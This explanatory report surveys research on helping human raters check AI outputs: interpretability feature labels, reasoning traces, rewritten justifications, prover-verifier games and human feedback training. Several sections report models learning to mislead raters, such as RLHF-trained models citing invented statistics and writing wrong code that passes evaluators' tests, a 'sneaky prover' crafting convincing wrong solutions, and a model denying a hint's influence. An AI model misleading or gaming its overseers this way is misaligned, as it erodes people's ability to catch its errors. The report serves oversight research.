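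In 43.5 per cent of those cases, the automatic label was vague or wrong. Another 11 per cent were mistakes by the judge, and 18 per cent involved features that are active too rarely to describe well. Only about 27 per cent were clear errors in the new descriptions. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its Neuronpedia label was about technical terms for computational or algorithmic processes, while the new description correctly mentioned comparisons and contrasts.

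Li and colleagues measured the 43.5 per cent only on cases where two descriptions of the same feature disagreed completely, and bad labels are bound to be more common there than among labels in general. Their test on 1,550 features kept out of the training is a better guide to ordinary labels. A program used the automatic labels to predict how active each feature would be on each word, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with the actual activity, so the labels carried real information but missed a good deal.

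*DECODE* roughly estimates how often labels are adequate. Three language models each labelled the 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B. Three interpretability researchers then each spent about two hours comparing labels with examples and made between 138 and 168 judgements, which software extended to the remaining features. By this method, 45 to 51 per cent of the features had labels that captured what their examples had in common. Most of the others were active on examples with no common pattern, so no label could have been right. These percentages are uncertain because the software's judgements often differed from those of an author who had more time for each feature.

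A rule based only on automatic scores identified 10 per cent of the features without a pattern and classed 58 per cent as well explained, whereas the researchers identified between 67 and 87 per cent. The standard was again the author's judgements, made with help from a language model.

The scores can fail in this way even if the AI judge agrees with people. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the scoring for 30 features, and the AI judge's predictions matched theirs 97.3 per cent of the time. But *DECODE*'s scores, for example, test whether a label separates passages that activate the feature from random ones. "Mathematics" would pass that test for a feature that is active only on the word "algebra", because most random passages contain no mathematics. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs an AI judge to be wary of even vaguer labels, such as "things", "terms" and "important words".

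#### What a rater loses without the examples

Suppose a rater is checking an answer about diet, and the display lists the "rather than" feature under its Neuronpedia label. The rater could conclude that the model was doing something computational, when the answer only contained a contrast. The rater couldn't notice the mistake from the label alone, but could from a few examples containing "rather than".

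Examples also show how broad a feature is, whether it responds to spelling or meaning, and whether it has any pattern at all. Raters can't tell from a label alone that a feature has no pattern.

Even examples can leave out exceptions. One of the researchers testing *DECODE* found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a feature of its own. The exception was visible only when the two sets of examples were side by side. If a monitoring display relied on a feature for password requests, a gap like this would make it miss some requests, and the inactive feature would wrongly reassure the rater.

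The order in which people see the material may also affect their judgements. One of the three researchers read the labels before the examples. For one feature, the labels had the idea "missing" in common, so the researcher searched the examples for it, found few matches and rejected the labels. On a closer look, the researcher found the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted". This researcher reversed three judgements for the same reason, while the two who read the examples first reversed none. Three people are too few to establish the effect, but showing the examples first would take no extra work.

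The researchers took 45 to 56 seconds per feature to decide whether the labels fitted, even though they already knew how features work. At that speed, a rater would need 7.5 to 9.3 minutes to check ten labels, which is at least half of the 15 minutes that one of Google's raters had for an entire response.

### Reasoning text as a readout of causes

A reasoning trace can also serve as a readout if the rater reads it to find out what led the model to its answer. Checking whether the steps are correct is a different task.

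In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people reading a model's reasoning can identify which earlier sentences caused a later one. The researchers cut the reasoning off before a given sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the next sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. They switched off the randomness in the model's writing so that only the deletion could explain a change.

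They did this with traces from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 school arithmetic problems that both models solved correctly. They used the results to make 50 questions. Each question showed a trace with one target sentence and four earlier candidate sentences, exactly one of which was a cause of the target, along with how the target would begin if that cause were missing. Eighty people with university degrees answered all 50 questions, with a bonus for the top half.

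They were right 29.0 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 25 per cent. Nobody scored above 48 per cent. People spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, but taking longer did not help, and neither did a technical background. On 25 of the questions, at least half the people chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40 per cent of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42 per cent.)

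One question shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When that sentence was deleted, the model began to plan what to work out first. Another candidate looks like the obvious source because it repeats the numbers from the problem, including the 60 metres. Deleting it made no such difference, presumably because the model could still find the numbers in the problem.

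The 29 per cent is an average of two quite different results. People scored 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so they had some sense of what influenced that model, but they scored 20.9 per cent on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. With only two models and 50 questions, the average could easily have come out higher or lower.

The definition of a cause is also narrow. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the model needs the fact. A sentence such as "let me break this down" can change what the model writes next without affecting its final answer. Levy and colleagues did not test whether people can tell which steps the answer depends on, and people may be better at that.

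The result still matters for tools such as ReasonDiag, which draw links between the steps of a trace. Those links are useful for checking whether the argument is coherent, but they may not show what influenced the model.

#### Causes that the text leaves out

A trace may not mention the cause of the model's answer. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint at the end, such as "Hint: A". They chose the questions so that the hint changed the model's answer about half the time. When they asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer, it said yes only 8.6 per cent of the time. A rater who believed the model would usually have concluded that the hint made no difference.

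After Qwen3-8B was trained on examples of how its answers changed, it correctly predicted both whether an answer would change and what it would change to in 83.4 per cent of cases, up from 8.9 per cent before training. A different model with the same training reached 58.1 per cent. The questions were all short and had one obvious hint, so it is uncertain how well such training would work for the many influences on a long answer. Li and colleagues recommend confirming a model's description of itself by direct experiment when the stakes are high.

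In *Unreliable narrators*, Alona Fyshe of the Canadian institute Amii goes further, arguing that people should not use a chain of thought to ensure safety, or even to debug a model. This is too strong if it means that raters should ignore the trace. They can use it to catch a false premise or a wrong sum, even if it doesn't show what caused the answer. But a trace with no sign of a bad motive or a forbidden shortcut is weak evidence that there was none.

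### No direct comparison for raters

No published experiment appears to have compared feature labels, activating examples and feature graphs as aids for people rating a language model's outputs. Existing studies test either whether people can interpret features or whether they like a tool, and neither kind of study shows that a readout helps people reject wrong answers.

In *CafGa* (2025), people compared three sets of scores for how much each part of a text had affected a language model's output, and picked the set they found most informative about the model's logic and correctness. This measured their preference, not their accuracy. In *ConceptViz*, 12 computer science students, all with experience in language model research, tried the paper's tool for exploring features.

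*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool with a more direct use for raters. It lists how often a model makes mistakes when each feature is active, which could warn a rater of a possible error even if the rater doesn't know what the feature means. In the study, people had 30 minutes to explore a model that sorts news articles by topic, and one of their tasks was to look for features linked to its errors. The sessions were open-ended and had no comparison group, so they can't show whether such warnings would improve anyone's verdicts.

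A proper test would have raters judge the same right and wrong answers with no readout, with labels alone, with labels and examples, or with a graph. It would measure how many right and how many wrong answers they accepted, and how long they took. It should also use unedited automatically generated labels, including the bad ones, because hand-checked labels would make the readouts look more useful than they would be in practice.

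## Rewriting and training justifications to be checkable

A developer can also change the justification itself, either by rewriting it after the model has answered or by training the model to write differently. A clearer style can be enough when the rater already has the information needed to spot the error. For example, if a model uses 10 tiles for both sides of the bathroom but the question gives a different number for one side, a clearer layout can reveal the mistake. But if a model states that Albert Einstein was born in Munich, someone has to add the fact that he was born in Ulm, because rearranging the explanation won't supply it.

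### Do better models write more checkable justifications?

Zhu and colleagues tested this using three small language models as raters and v_bal, their score that weights right and wrong answers equally. They followed two open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference training (learning from pairs of answers with one labelled as better) and final release. The table gives Tulu's results on school arithmetic. Its last four columns show how often raters given the justification reached the correct verdict. "Looked right" means that raters accepted the answer when they saw it alone.

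| Stage | Accuracy | v_bal | Wrong, looked right | Wrong, looked wrong | Right, looked wrong | Right, looked right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 |
| Fine-tuned | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 |
| Preference-trained | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 |
| Final | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 |

Verifiability rose more with this training than Zhu and colleagues conclude. They say the training raises accuracy but barely changes verifiability, yet the final model's v_bal was 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the base model's in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. Most of the rise came with fine-tuning.

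Preference training made wrong answers harder to catch. For Tulu's wrong answers that had looked right, the score fell from 0.717 to 0.602. That fall alone could be noise, since the paper's tables give the final model three different scores for the same cell and benchmark (0.656, 0.506 and 0.424). But the score for wrong answers that had looked wrong fell in all eight combinations, and the score for those that had looked right fell in six. The score for right answers that had looked wrong rose in all eight, so raters had mainly become readier to accept answers. Averaging Tulu's cells in pairs gives a d' (how well raters distinguish right answers from wrong ones) of about 2.2 before preference training and 2.1 after, while c (their bias, where lower means readier to accept) moves from about −0.3 to −0.5.

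Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every response more fluent, which hides the signs of a wrong one. Alternatively, the errors may have changed. Tulu's share of wrong answers fell from 34 to 18 per cent during this training, and the remaining ones were probably on harder problems, where raters would struggle with any explanation.

The same doubt applies to their comparison of seven models. On school arithmetic, DeepSeek-V3 was 95.9 per cent accurate with a v_bal of 0.569, while the much smaller Llama3.1-8B was 77.9 per cent accurate with a v_bal of 0.804. But DeepSeek-V3 made few mistakes, and they may be on problems that are also too hard for the raters. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick on competition mathematics, where it was 90.3 per cent accurate and had the highest v_bal of the seven, at 0.833. The comparison is good evidence that higher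 accuracy doesn't ensure verifiability, but weaker evidence that more capable models give worse explanations.

### Changing only the style

Zhu and colleagues then had Tulu rewrite the justifications of three small models while keeping each final answer. One style used numbered steps, one used formal and consistent wording, and one cut repetition. On school arithmetic, all three styles lowered v_bal for all three models, by 0.015 to 0.080. Cutting repetition lowered it the most, perhaps because it can remove the second mention of a number that contradicts the first. On the other benchmarks, the changes in v_bal ranged from −0.017 to +0.043.

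They also tried matching the wording to the model's confidence, which they measured in three ways, by rewriting the least confident answers to sound unsure. If low confidence had reliably identified the answers likely to be wrong, hedging only those should have worked best. In most cases, though, the best policy was to hedge every answer or none, and the gain was usually below 0.02. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, people were less likely to accept answers that ended with a statement of doubt, but this helps a rater only if the answers that express doubt are the incorrect ones.

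### Reflect-and-rephrase

The two methods that did raise v_bal both bring in information from outside the original justification. Reflect-and-rephrase compares the model's solution with other solutions to the same problem:

1. A language model reads the main solution and the alternatives. It notes whether the answers agree, which steps differ, and which reasoning seems more reliable.
2. The same model rewrites the main solution using those notes. It has to keep the final answer, state doubtful steps tentatively and point out likely errors, without mentioning the other solutions.

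Suppose the main solution to the bathroom problem gives 25 square feet, and most of the alternatives use 20 tiles for the length and give 50. The rewrite might read:

> The width is 10 tiles of 6 inches each, or 5 feet. The length is also taken as 10 tiles, or 5 feet. This step is probably wrong, because the question gives 20 tiles for the length. With 5 feet for both sides, the area is 25 square feet.

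The table shows the change in v_bal for this method and for oracle-rephrase, which Zhu and colleagues used only on factual questions. The exam questions cover many academic subjects, and the "misconceptions" test has questions that models tend to answer confidently but wrongly.

| Model | Reflect: arithmetic | Reflect: competition maths | Reflect: exam questions | Reflect: misconceptions | Oracle: exam questions | Oracle: misconceptions |
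|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | +0.027 | +0.040 | +0.036 | +0.007 | +0.086 | +0.069 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | +0.048 | +0.024 | 0.000 | −0.069 | +0.066 | +0.038 |
| OLMo2-7B | +0.083 | +0.061 | +0.006 | −0.027 | +0.045 | +0.026 |

Reflect-and-rephrase helped with mathematics for all three models. On arithmetic, Tulu's score for wrong answers that had looked right rose from 0.424 to 0.606. But the method sometimes added warnings to good answers. On competition maths, Llama's score for right answers that had looked wrong dropped from 0.729 to 0.679.

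The method depends on the solutions disagreeing. A model with a misconception may repeat it in every attempt, leaving no disagreement to find. This may be why Tulu's score for wrong answers that had looked right fell by 0.225 on the misconceptions test. When the solutions do disagree, a developer could just submit the majority answer, 50. Zhu and colleagues kept the answers fixed to isolate the effect of the justification, so it is unclear how much the rewrite would add after a majority vote.

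### Oracle-rephrase

Oracle-rephrase has an outside model check the facts:

1. Tulu lists the claims in the justification that someone could check.
2. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges each claim correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and briefly explains why.
3. Tulu rewrites the justification with a visible note after each claim that did not pass.

For the question about Einstein's birthplace, a rewritten justification might read:

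> Einstein was born in Munich in 1879. (NOTE: Einstein was born in Ulm. His family moved to Munich in 1880.) The answer is Munich.

This raised v_bal for all three models on both factual tests. The biggest gain was for Llama on the exam questions, where the score for wrong answers that had looked right rose from 0.293 to 0.509. Raters still accepted about half of those answers.

The "oracle" is much stronger than the models it checks and could probably answer many of the questions itself. A developer supervising its most capable model has no stronger model to use as the oracle, but could use documents or web searches instead. Both methods also give the rater another AI's opinion. Raters might follow a mistaken note, as they followed wrong verdicts in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

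### Display or content?

No person rated any of these rewrites. Zhu and colleagues compared their language-model raters with students only on the original mathematics justifications, so their conclusion that presentation alone doesn't help applies only to language models reading text. Zhou and colleagues found that people located errors better when the same reasoning appeared in an interactive format instead of plain text.

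The two results are compatible. In Larkin and Simon's account, a good layout saves the reader from searching. A language model reading a short solution doesn't have to scroll or keep its place, and the raters here were given no colours or diagrams, so the layout could save them little searching. The rewriting could also have changed the content. Under the instructions for numbered steps, Tulu had to fill in any step the original had skipped, and a small model could add a mistake or hide one in doing so.

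So language models are a poor test of whether a layout works for people. Their results are more likely to apply to people when the justification lacks a necessary fact, since a person can't find it there either.

### Training a model to be checked

Rewriting does not change the original model. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained the model itself to produce legible solutions, meaning that a reader can tell whether they are correct.

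OpenAI researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school arithmetic problems, rewarding it only for right answers and not for solutions that were easy to check. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

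The alternative is a game with three roles. A helpful prover tries to convince a verifier with correct solutions, and a sneaky prover tries to convince it with wrong ones. The same large model plays both provers, with different instructions. The verifier is a smaller model that tries to tell right solutions from wrong ones. In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds, then train the provers against it. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting the helpful prover's correct solutions, and the sneaky prover cannot fool it.

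The provers' reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's solutions to that problem:

- If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1.
- If V′ is positive and the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky), the reward is V′.
- If V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role, the reward is −V′.

Suppose a prover writes four solutions that the verifier scores at 4, 3, 1 and 0. The average is 2, so V′ is 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the first solution is right and the second is wrong, the helpful prover's rewards are 2, −1, −1 and −1, while the sneaky prover's would be −2, 1, −1 and −1.

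The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In an early round, its solution to a problem about lemonade sales relied on speculation about the seller's relatives. In a later round, the problem was to split the cost of paint between two flatmates with 1,150 square feet to cover, where a $50 gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution was orderly but gave 1150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which led to four gallons instead of three and a cost of $100 per flatmate instead of $75.

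#### The human test and the cost in accuracy

In the main human test, 75 contractors each judged a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds per solution. The researchers dropped four contractors who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgements. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were about as legible as those of the model before training, and many more of them were correct. The game therefore prevented the loss of legibility that comes from rewarding right answers alone.

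The evidence that people caught fewer sneaky solutions in later rounds is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain the decline. The same pilot tested training that rewarded provers only for convincing the verifier. Human accuracy did not change significantly, so there is no good evidence that repeatedly retraining the verifier is enough without the separate roles.

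Training for legibility reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the game-trained model scored about 60 per cent on the arithmetic test, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues found that results also depended on the verifier's size, measured by training compute. Training worked when the verifier was about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size. A verifier ten times smaller than the bottom of that range made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate but poorly legible solutions. They caution that they did not tune the settings for every size.

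#### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model find the answer and another rewrite its reasoning to be readable. Kim and Lee built such a system, in which they train a solver only to be right, then freeze it and train a translator to rewrite its solutions. A faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky one argues for a wrong answer. On 1,024 arithmetic problems, the solver was 57.0 per cent accurate and the translated solutions were 56.9 per cent accurate. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3 per cent, though they note that its prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its accuracy.

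The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, but the paper did not test whether people could check the translations. It reports only that the text became shorter and more structured. The models were also small and old (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and a verifier with 1.5 billion).

Translations of wrong solutions matter most to a rater, but the reward does little to encourage the translator to expose their mistakes. It penalizes the translator more for making a wrong solution look doubtful than for making it look convincing. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation with a below-average verifier score gets −2, while the penalty for an above-average score is at most about 1.7 with four translations per solution.

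Separate translation also means that the rater reads an account written after the solver settled on its answer, which may not be faithful to what led the solver there. But it leaves the solver's own reasoning free of pressure to look good. Kirchner and colleagues warn that such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions.

### When a rater's approval is the reward

A prover-verifier game uses an answer key to decide which solutions to reward. Much training relies on human approval instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to score well on it. If people or the reward model give high ratings to persuasive but wrong answers, RLHF can reward the language model for being persuasive.

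Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge the chosen answer and could read the passage. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general user preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot had mostly written simple tests.

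| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

(The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

Training barely improved the models' correctness but made their errors harder to spot. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and cited invented statistics that looked authoritative. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One passed only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's wrong program passed 58.3 per cent but was easier to recognise as wrong. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training,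 so the missed errors were not due to less effort.

#### What the judge could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this training. The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not check whether the language model's answer was correct. The language model received a passage cut so short that GPT-4o judged 86 to 88 per cent of the questions unanswerable, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

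They reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original setup. In another run, with the newer language model but the passage cut as before, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. This doesn't fit their claim that the missing text caused all of the original problem, and the choice of model probably mattered too.

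Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, since human judges often can't consult everything. The critique covers only one of the three settings in full and did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people accepted more wrong outputs still stands for those models. The critics also accept the general risk. But the original experiment can no longer show how large the effect would be in well-run training.

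The rerun is encouraging for the design of raters' displays. When both the model and its judge could see the passage, being right was a good way for the model to earn the reward, whereas a judge who sees only an argument can reward little besides how good it sounds.

### A format that stays fixed during training

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) argue that the errors left after training on human approval tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They are discussing AI-written safety research, which often has no answer key. They did not test this experimentally, but their reasoning also applies to a display that raters use throughout training.

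Suppose a format lets raters catch 90 per cent of arithmetic slips and 30 per cent of misread questions, and a model makes 50 mistakes of each kind. Raters catch 45 + 15 = 60 of the 100. If training removes as many mistakes of each kind as raters caught, 5 slips and 35 misreadings remain. Raters now catch 4.5 + 10.5 = 15 of the 40, or 38 per cent, so the format looks much worse even though it hasn't changed.

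This has some benefit, because the number of uncaught mistakes has fallen from 40 to 25. The outcome is worse if the model keeps making mistakes and learns to present them in a way the format doesn't expose, as the evaluators' results in the programming task suggest. For example, if raters see a graph of the reasoning, a model could learn to connect every number in the question to some step, whether or not the step uses it correctly. If a tool leaves out failed attempts, the model could learn that raters never penalise what happens in those attempts.

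Testing the format on the model's errors before training therefore poorly predicts how it will perform later. Developers would need to repeat the test on natural errors from the latest version and record how many wrong answers raters accept, since approval could rise because the answers are better or because the wrong ones are more convincing. They would also need a slower check, such as review by an expert with the full record and no time limit, and would need to never reward the model for passing it. Prover-verifier games similarly train a new verifier each round, and developers could retrain raters on the latest mistakes or change the display.

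Bowkis and colleagues expect that better review interfaces won't be enough for the hardest judgements, and would instead try to break those judgements into easier parts. It is unknown how quickly a particular format loses its value. None of these experiments trained one copy of a model on ratings made with plain text and another on ratings made with a graph, then compared how many of each copy's mistakes new raters caught using each format.

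## How raters differ from learners

Much of the advice on presenting explanations comes from research on teaching, and many experiments on AI reasoning used students. Learners read an explanation to understand or remember its subject, while raters read one to decide whether an output is correct, so a format that works for learners may not work for raters.

| | Learner | Rater |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Understand and remember the subject | Decide whether this output is correct |
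| Prior knowledge | Usually little, and the author writes with that in mind | Anything from none to a referee's expertise |
| Time | Extra time on one text can pay off later | Extra time on one item comes out of the others |
| Repetition | A few texts that build on each other | Many items, often unrelated |
| Incentives | Grades or interest in the subject | Pay, sometimes with a bonus for accuracy |
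| Feedback | Exercises and tests expose misunderstandings | Often none |

A student who spends ten minutes on the bathroom-tile problem can use the method again in an exam, but a rater who does the same produces only one verdict, and the next item may be about contract law. AISI lists it as an open question whether more time to reflect would help raters, given that they would then produce fewer judgements to train on. According to Masis and colleagues (2023), whom AISI also cites, the best policy is to decide very easy and very hard cases quickly. That leaves a rater's extra time for the cases in between, whereas a learner may do best to spend longest on the hardest material.

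A learner can also usually assume the text is correct. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) points out that someone reading a proof to understand it starts by trusting that it is valid because of its author or source. Someone checking the proof can't make that assumption.

Some teachers use wrong examples on purpose. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) combines 177 results from 42 papers on the practice. It found that learners gained more from a wrong example when they also got an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. Teachers can give this help because they know where the error is, but nobody knows in advance where a new model output is wrong.

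Feedback matters because people are poor at judging how well they have checked something. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), 80.0 per cent of participants were confident that they could prove whether one solution was correct, but only 47.8 per cent were right. If both figures cover the same people, at least 32 per cent were confident and wrong. A student who makes this mistake finds out when the work is marked, but a rater may never find out, because a developer who already knew the right verdict would have little reason to pay for another one.

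Paying raters for accuracy seems to make them slightly more careful. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, an accuracy bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4 to 67.1 per cent on the uncertain sentences that the AI got wrong (p = 0.049), but it did not significantly change their accuracy on the uncertain sentences as a whole.

### What research on learning found about format

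Much of this research builds on cognitive load theory, which starts from the limits of working memory. Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about and has room for only a few unfamiliar items. Knowledge eases this limit by grouping items into larger units called schemas. Someone who has often calculated areas treats "width times length" as one idea, while a beginner has to keep track of two numbers, their units and what to do with them. Searching through a badly arranged explanation also takes up working memory, which leaves less for understanding the subject.

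People generally learn more from words and a picture than from words alone, as long as they don't have to keep searching between the two. If a drawing of the heart numbers the chambers and names them in a key at the foot of the page, the reader has to search, and the extra effort this takes is called the split-attention effect. Writing each name on its chamber removes the search. A reader who can already name the chambers gains nothing from these labels but still has to read past them, which is called the redundancy effect. According to *the expertise reversal effect* (2019), a summary of the research, the redundancy effect replaces the split-attention effect as a learner gains experience.

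Expertise reversal occurs when help for novices hinders people who know more. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment by Oksa and colleagues (2010) with extracts from Shakespeare's plays. Some readers saw only the original text, and others also saw a modern translation and notes on every line. Novices learned more with the notes, but Shakespeare experts learned more without them. The usual explanation is that experts can't help processing the notes, even though they already know the content.

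Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports on a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod that supports the effect. The meta-analysis covers 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants.

Learners also do better when they work harder at a text. Inglis and Alcock describe a 1994 study in which school students who explained a biology text to themselves as they read it learned more than students who read it twice. In 2007 Ainsworth and Burcham gave readers a short training package that defined self-explanation, showed examples and presented evidence that it works. The training raised scores on a later comprehension test by 30 per cent.

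#### Which conclusions carry over

The advice about split attention probably applies to raters too, because they also have to find the pieces of information that belong together. Consistent with this, the interactive formats tested by Zhou and colleagues kept the question beside the reasoning and did well, while argument maps failed on visual puzzles, where the shapes were in a separate picture.

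Advice about directing learners' attention applies poorly to raters. A textbook author who highlights a number knows it is the right one, but software may highlight the wrong number in a model's answer. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, students accepted more wrong answers when they saw highlights. Advice about what to leave out also applies poorly, because a rater may need to see an agent's failed attempts, while a learner rarely needs to see an author's.

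Learning studies also usually test what people remember or can apply, which doesn't show whether they would notice an error.

It is less clear whether self-explanation suits raters. Asking why each line follows from the last is close to what a rater should do anyway, and Inglis and Alcock think similar training could plausibly help students check proofs. But they had not tested this, and for raters the gain in accuracy would have to justify the extra time.

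### What happened when raters gained practice

The closest thing to an expertise-reversal experiment on raters is the later wave of the study by Jain and colleagues. In an earlier wave, evidence-only assistance (search results and quotations) had helped people check the 280 sentences on which the AI was least sure. The later wave drew on the same pool of online workers, many of them now more practised, and had four groups averaging 471 people. One group had no assistance, one saw only the evidence, and two saw the evidence along with the AI's reasoning and verdicts. One of those two also saw the AI's confidence score.

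Unassisted raters were now right on 82.7 per cent of the full set of sentences, up from 75.1 per cent in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences they scored 74.1 per cent, up from 67.3 per cent. Evidence-only assistance no longer made a significant difference on those sentences. Raters who saw everything, including the confidence score, did worse than unassisted raters, at 70.0 against 74.1 per cent (p = 0.004). Raters who saw verdicts without the confidence score did not do significantly worse than unassisted raters.

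The quotations stopped helping, which looks like expertise reversal. Practised raters with no help did about as well as less practised raters had done with quotations (73.3 per cent), so the quotations may have become redundant, as the notes were for the Shakespeare experts.

The harm from verdicts has a simpler explanation. The AI was right on only 60.5 per cent of the uncertain sentences, so the more accurate raters are, the more accuracy they lose by adopting its verdict. Suppose raters adopt it without thinking on a random 30 per cent of these sentences. Someone who would otherwise be right 74.1 per cent of the time loses about four points, roughly the gap that the study found, while someone who would be right 67.3 per cent of the time loses only two. If redundant text were the cause instead, practised raters should also lose accuracy on sentences that the AI got right. Splitting the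 later results by whether the AI was right would therefore help tell the two explanations apart.

Jain and colleagues did not assign experience at random. They opened the later wave to everyone in the pool, and some people had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Those who kept returning may already have been better or more motivated. They may also have taken more care. Raters in the first wave completed about 25 ratings an hour, compared with 13 across the later groups, but three of those four groups had assistance, which slows people down. People could also join more than one later group. Researchers could test the effect of experience more cleanly by training a random half of a group of new raters and then showing both halves the same displays.

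The differences between displays were small by then. When the AI's judgement was used for sentences where its confidence was high, and the majority vote of practised raters for the rest, overall accuracy was 90.3 per cent without assistance and 90.5 per cent with quotations. It was 88.9 per cent when raters saw everything, still above the AI's 87.7 per cent alone. A developer with experienced raters could drop the assistant's display and lose almost no accuracy, at least on this task.

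### How experts and students check proofs

Practice on a rating task differs from expertise in a subject. Inglis and Alcock compared 12 research mathematicians with 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University in England. Everyone judged six short proofs on a screen, with no time limit, while cameras recorded where they looked.

Three of the proofs had clear mistakes. One was meant to show that if the square of a whole number is divisible by 3, then so is the number. It starts by writing the number as 3m, which already assumes that the number is divisible by 3. Of the 18 students, 11 accepted this proof. The students rejected the three flawed proofs in 26 of 54 judgments, while all 12 mathematicians rejected all three.

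The students spent 55 per cent of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45 per cent for the mathematicians, though they did not spend significantly less time on the proofs overall. The mathematicians moved their eyes from one line to another about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students, and nearly all the extra moves were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock suggest that the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason why a line follows from the one before.

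A closer analysis of one proof supports this only moderately. The mathematicians looked back 14.9 more times on the steps that needed an unstated reason than on the other steps, and the students looked back 5.0 more times. But six steps needed a reason and only two did not, so a group that looked back more often on every step would also show a bigger gap.

Inglis and Alcock propose, but did not test, two changes to the way proofs are written. Using fewer symbols might leave students more attention for the logic. Stating the reasons that proofs leave out would let readers evaluate them without first having to work them out. However, they expect an expertise reversal with this second change, because the added detail that helps weaker students could distract stronger ones. A display for raters could show these reasons by default and let experienced raters hide them.

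Designers should be wary of relying on experts' descriptions of how they check work. In earlier interviews, mathematicians said they skimmed a whole proof before reading it line by line. In an eye-tracking experiment, however, mathematicians first looked at the last line about halfway through their reading time, which is too late for an initial skim. One said afterwards that she usually skims first, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't done so here. The proofs were short, so mathematicians may still skim long ones.

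Experts also disagree. On the three proofs whose validity is debatable, the mathematicians split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6. Some objected to the style, while others were unsure what the proof was allowed to assume. A developer who asks experts whether an AI's proof is correct needs to specify how much the proof may leave out. Otherwise, some of the disagreement will be about standards of proof.

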